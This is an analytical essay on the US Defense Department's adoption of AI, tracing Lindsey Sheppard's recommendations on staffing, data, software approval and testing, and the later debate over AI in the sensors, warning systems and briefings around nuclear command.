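The report rested on the claim that AI was "highly problem-specific and context-dependent", and that progress in one field was very hard to carry into another, even a closely related one. In 2018 the evidence supported this. The Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable* noted that DeepMind's AlphaZero could master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but that DeepMind had to train a separate version for each game, and none could apply what it had learned to another. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but researchers who used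 it elsewhere told INFORMS that people had to prepare a lot of data before it could contribute.

General-purpose models have overturned the first half of the claim. Developers train one model on enormous amounts of text, code and images, and users tell it in ordinary language what they want. As of late 2026, a single model can write software, translate documents, interpret photographs and prove theorems without separate training for each job. The Pentagon now buys such models. In July 2025 it announced deals with xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to spread their most advanced models across the military, according to DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025).

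The term "context-dependent" has held up better. A general model can't use a squadron's repair records unless somebody gives it access, and it has probably been trained on few classified radar signals. Good results on public tests don't establish how well it will perform with damaged sensors and an enemy trying to mislead it.

The report's advice to spread investment across many firms has held up worst. The stated reason was that each problem needed its own solution, and many of the small firms it favored existed to build them. But the big advances came from a few very well-funded laboratories. Now the danger of depending on one supplier is a different reason to use several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) studies such dependencies and market concentration, sorting relationships between organizations into layers that include capital, research, security and talent. Small firms can still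 adapt models that others have trained, but this is a narrower role than the report gave them.

The debt argument still holds, but the timing has changed. General models can help clean records, label images and rewrite old software, so an organization doesn't have to finish all that work before AI becomes useful. But using them doesn't remove the need for authorization to access a classified database, or change the rules for promotion. Later testimony published by CSIS, *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, still attributed military advantage to "the people, the bureaucracy and the data infrastructure" as well as to code.

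Most of the other recommendations did not depend on the premise. Software that changes every few weeks still needs a flexible budget, and allies still need compatible data. Hiring matters as much as before, although agencies need fewer people to build models from scratch and more who can connect them to military systems and catch their mistakes. The case for reliability tools has become stronger because a general-purpose model, unlike a program that labels drone video, has no fixed list of jobs to test, and its users will keep finding new ones after testing ends.

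## Lindsey Sheppard on AI in the Pentagon and in nuclear forces

After the November report, Lindsey Sheppard applied the ecosystem idea to a single organization, DOD. She was an engineer by training and wrote more about personnel rules, old computers and badly kept records than about weapons.

In an early 2019 article in The Hill, Sheppard welcomed President Trump's executive order on AI and DOD's new AI strategy, but pointed out that individual agencies would now have to carry them out. Few of them had a store of ready-to-use data like Project Maven's.

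Sheppard gave agencies three priorities: people, data and software buying. She said they had to train their staff and put them in jobs where they could use what they learned. The Air Force was starting to treat programming languages like foreign languages, offering extra pay and suitable assignments to people who knew them. Besides collecting more data, agencies had to check its quality, decide who could use it and control what came in. They also had to stop buying software the way they bought hardware.

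### What was holding DOD back

Sheppard gave a fuller diagnosis in *Accelerating the Defense Department's AI Adoption*, a 2020 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. DOD had adopted ethical principles for AI that February and had many AI projects under way, but she thought none of its initiatives had fixed the underlying problems.

The technology was immature and easy to fool. Researchers had found that a sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. DOD had no system for testing AI products for weaknesses like this, so it could not properly judge what vendors sold it. Its buying rules also treated a product as finished on delivery, but a vision system needs changes whenever someone finds a new way to fool it.

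DOD also lacked people who understood AI and was poorly equipped to hire them. Recruiting managers often knew too little to assess technical applicants, and the department had not decided where to put new staff. Companies usually paid more. Some people in the defense community resisted the whole effort, arguing that computer specialists dislike hierarchy and would never fit in, a view Sheppard considered a stereotype.

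Python is a standard language for machine learning, but DOD computers came without it and employees were not allowed to install it, so an analyst who knew how to build a simple model could not try it at her own desk. Until June 2019, the military used floppy disks in controlling its nuclear weapons. Often nobody had collected the data an AI system would need, and much of the existing data was full of errors or inaccessible outside the office that held it.

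Sheppard also thought DOD had explained its policy poorly. The public could not tell how many AI projects DOD had or what they cost, partly because people used "AI", "autonomy" and "automation" interchangeably. The best-known rule, Directive 3000.09, dealt with the human role in selecting and attacking targets. It did not cover programs that predict engine failures or sort intelligence reports, so most of DOD's AI fell outside it. Without a clear policy, parts of the technology industry were uneasy about companies that worked with the military.

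The JAIC, DOD's central AI office, could encourage the armed services to start AI projects but could not allocate funds or order them to begin. DOD's planning was also slow. It had started work on the programs for fiscal years 2022 to 2026 in 2019, when no one could know what AI would be able to do in those years.

Sheppard cited a survey by IBM and GovLoop in which 49 percent of defense and intelligence professionals named the budget as their main constraint. The other options were a lack of skills, uncertainty about which option was best, low priority and culture. The survey did not offer bad data, slow security clearances or network permissions as answers, so it cannot show how the budget compared with these obstacles, which take up most of her brief.

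### Four recommendations

Sheppard's first recommendation was that DOD modernize its computers, software buying and data. She also wanted it to fund research that companies had little reason to pay for, including security, testing, specialized AI chips, and "counter-AI" methods for defeating an enemy's systems and protecting one's own. Chips were the weakest item, because companies have since invested enormous sums in them.

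Sheppard's third recommendation was that every organization using AI funding should measure what it got in return, because she expected the excitement about AI to fade and Congress to start asking about results. This advice is somewhat at odds with her first recommendation. An office that spends three years cleaning up its records may have nothing to show after two, and a demand for early results could push it to produce an impressive demonstration instead.

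The last recommendation was about talent, starting with faster security clearances, which the November 2018 report had also recommended. In the middle of fiscal 2019, a secret clearance took 234 days on average and a top secret clearance took 422. Congress had ordered DOD to cut these to 30 and 90 days by December 2021. Sheppard also proposed a separate pay scale for technical staff, like those at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a career track that would let specialists advance while remaining specialists.

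### The record since 2020

In May 2023 Gregory Allen, by then head of CSIS's AI center, asked why DOD software routinely took years when two Ukrainian volunteers could build a tool for spotting camouflaged targets and get it to soldiers within weeks. His study, *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, drew on dozens of interviews and had funding from Applied Intuition, which sells software for autonomous vehicles. Many interviewees described problems that Sheppard had listed three years earlier.

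Missing software was still a problem. Every program on a DOD network needs an "authority to operate", a security approval that routinely took 6 to 18 months across the government. A student can download TensorFlow, a free machine learning toolkit, in minutes, but getting it onto a DOD network could take months of work. The officials who grant approval had little reason to hurry, since wrongly approving a program could hurt their careers more than wrongly rejecting one.

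DOD has partly solved this problem. Under a "continuous" authorization, an approved team can release updates without starting the process again, and teams on the Air Force's Platform One reported more than ten updates a day. The first approval still took just as long, according to CSIS. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new DOD guidance came into force in September 2026, six years after Sheppard complained about Python.

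Data have improved less. Some maintenance teams still kept records with pen and paper in 2023. In 2024, the manager of an Army AI project said its data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Navy was keeping only a tiny share of the data its warships produced.

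Later evidence also complicates Sheppard's explanation of Maven. The existing video was not enough on its own, and the project went on to employ about 400 people a year to label images. Even with the labeling, a former official told CSIS, a model trained on images of sunny deserts did worse in snow.

DOD has changed its job categories for AI workers more than the way it employs them. It created job codes for AI work in 2022, and the Army has since added AI and robotics careers. But one DOD organization gave an AI expert with a doctorate more than 40 people to supervise. Another hired a developer to build AI and then made the developer oversee contractors, because "the government doesn't write code". Steckler found that the Army's program for training AI scholars produced worse promotion results than the Army as a whole. In 2025, DOD lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce.

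In 2023, new AI staff could still wait more than a year for a security clearance, well past the deadline Congress had set. Neither the CSIS study nor Steckler's gives a newer average, so current waiting times are unconfirmed.

DOD went against Sheppard's advice on testing. A May 2025 memorandum cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Steckler accepts that troops can test a cheap drone in the field and throw it away if it fails, but he wants more testing for complex systems because soldiers won't use a system they don't trust. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

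### Money and rank

Congress became as demanding as Sheppard had predicted. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, told Steckler that he left a meeting with House appropriators feeling he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". He wanted room to experiment, but they wanted a line-by-line account of his request. In 2020 DOD began a pilot budget category that let software teams use the same money for development, purchase and operation. Congress approved 16 programs but refused to add more until it saw better data on the results. CSIS called the refusal a false economy. It also supported Sheppard's third recommendation, since DOD might have won more flexibility if it could have shown what the first programs achieved.

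Lack of control over money was a problem beyond the JAIC. In 2023 DOD announced Replicator, a plan to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had no budget line and depended on the armed services, which insisted on their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. DOD has since abolished its slow process for setting weapons requirements and merged many buying offices. Steckler sees a risk in these changes too, because companies could at least learn from the old process what the military needed.

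DOD also tried giving its AI office higher rank. The JAIC started under the chief information officer, but in 2022 DOD absorbed it into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had equal standing with the information and research offices. In August 2025 DOD moved the new office under research and engineering. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, called this a demotion that would slow adoption by treating working tools as experiments. Officials replied that the move would unify DOD's AI work without adding layers of review.

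Radha Plumb had led the office, so she had inside knowledge and a stake in its standing. Her best example was a heavily criticized command-and-control program that reached a basic working version in 18 months and worldwide use six months later. The office achieved this while it had high rank, but the example doesn't show that it needed the rank.

Events after the move count against the strongest version of the warning. DOD's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI-first" fighting force, and the military used Maven heavily in the war with Iran. Steckler quoted an intelligence official as saying that image recognition had raised the number of targets the system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. This is a large change in practice, although the number of targets processed is little evidence that they were the right ones.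 Steckler found that the faster strikes had not brought strategic success.

Most military AI still helps people handle information, as Project Maven did in 2017. Steckler's eight groups of barriers include those Sheppard identified, along with factories, training and the work of fitting machines into military units. His main case is drones, which makes manufacturing look more important than it would for software.

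DOD is now reorganizing around such machines. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo issued two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

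### Rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so the requirement's effect depends largely on who applies it.

DOD rewrote the directive in 2023, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to coordinate reviews. Michael Horowitz, who presented the revision for the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The revision did not close the gap Sheppard had identified, because the directive still covered only weapons and most military AI is used for other purposes.

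In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. It is unconfirmed whether DOD met the September deadline. A Senate panel had meanwhile approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

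Sheppard had asked whether a suicide drone was really different from a cruise missile that circles while it waits for a target. The argument over definitions has continued, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. This matters in contracts, because a company that refuses to help build such weapons has to know which weapons count. By 2026 the unease Sheppard described in 2020 had become a public dispute with some of DOD's most important suppliers. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out that year over the use of AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then faced resignations after signing contracts without the limits Anthropic had wanted.

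### Before the launch decision

Sheppard turned to nuclear forces in December 2020. CSIS's *Left of Launch* takes its title from military timelines, on which "left" means earlier. Sheppard opposed putting AI into the decision to use nuclear weapons. But she thought the public debate about that decision had drawn attention away from four less visible uses:

- security and defense
- intelligence and warning of attack
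- modeling, simulation and data analysis
- logistics and maintenance

Machine learning might help design the next ballistic missile or schedule its repairs. It might also identify an enemy's mobile missile launchers in satellite images and determine where to point the satellites next. Senior leaders might not know that AI was used for these tasks. Sheppard did not think DOD could keep AI out of every such system, so she recommended managing the risks where a ban was impractical.

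An error in one AI system could spread through others. Suppose a vision model mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for missile launchers leaving their base. Scheduling software turns more satellites toward the convoy, and the same model misidentifies the trucks in the new pictures. An analyst now has several reports that seem to confirm one another. A language model condenses them into a paragraph that expresses no doubt, and the president reads that a rival is dispersing its missiles. A human still decides what to do, but the decision is based on reports that all repeat the same error.

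The arithmetic explains why this is dangerous. If two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 100, and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day with probability

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

or about once in 27 years. If both rely on the same faulty model and always fail together, it will happen about once in 100 days. Officers who believe the systems are independent will trust the double alarm far more than they should.

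Maintenance software could also mislead leaders by wrongly reporting that many American missiles were out of order. A president might then doubt the country's ability to retaliate and feel pressure to act early.

### Is human control enough?

In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomed the agreement but thought it did not address the harder problem. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered the indirect use of AI, through the sensors, networks and intelligence tools around those systems, "all but certain".

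Shanahan worried about errors that pass from one system to another and about automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much, especially under time pressure. He gave Maven and large language models as examples of tools that seem remote from nuclear weapons but could still affect what leaders believe. DOD combined the two within a year, so his concern about such tools is no longer speculative, although nothing public shows that Maven's results have reached a nuclear warning.

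He also pointed out that AI could be dangerous even when it works well. Countries hide missiles on trucks and submarines so that some will survive a first strike. If AI could reliably find those missiles, a country might fear losing them and be tempted to use them first. Better testing would not remove this danger. But more accurate warning systems could prevent false alarms, and better monitoring could help verify arms control agreements.

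Two months later the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, published *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 32 experts. It raised the concern that a "human in the loop" may be "necessary but insufficient". This is close to Shanahan's view, but the interviewees emphasized deliberate attacks more. Several feared "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy could send a leader faked video of a trusted adviser, corrupt the data a warning is based on, or use personal information bought from data brokers to harass and deceive the people who run nuclear forces.

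One interviewee warned that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and that a president may assume from its polish that experienced people have already weighed the evidence. American presidents have sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and after a warning of attack they may have only minutes to choose among plans that others prepared.

In November 2021, Sheppard and three colleagues published a study of Russian and Chinese influence operations. According to CSIS, they questioned common assumptions about how likely such campaigns are to escalate a crisis. That question has become more urgent because convincing fakes are now cheap to make.

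The two 2025 works differ most in their remedies. Shanahan wants governments to trace every path by which AI could influence a nuclear decision, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Shaw and colleagues want Congress to set up a commission and to bring more commercial innovators into nuclear modernization, instead of mainly replacing Cold War systems with newer versions. New technology could make warnings more reliable, but each added system creates another path for the errors Shanahan describes.

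His disclosure rule is the easier place to start, but a label on a briefing will not help a president who has five minutes to read it. Officials would have to use the disclosures long before a crisis to find out which of their supposedly separate warnings depend on the same model.
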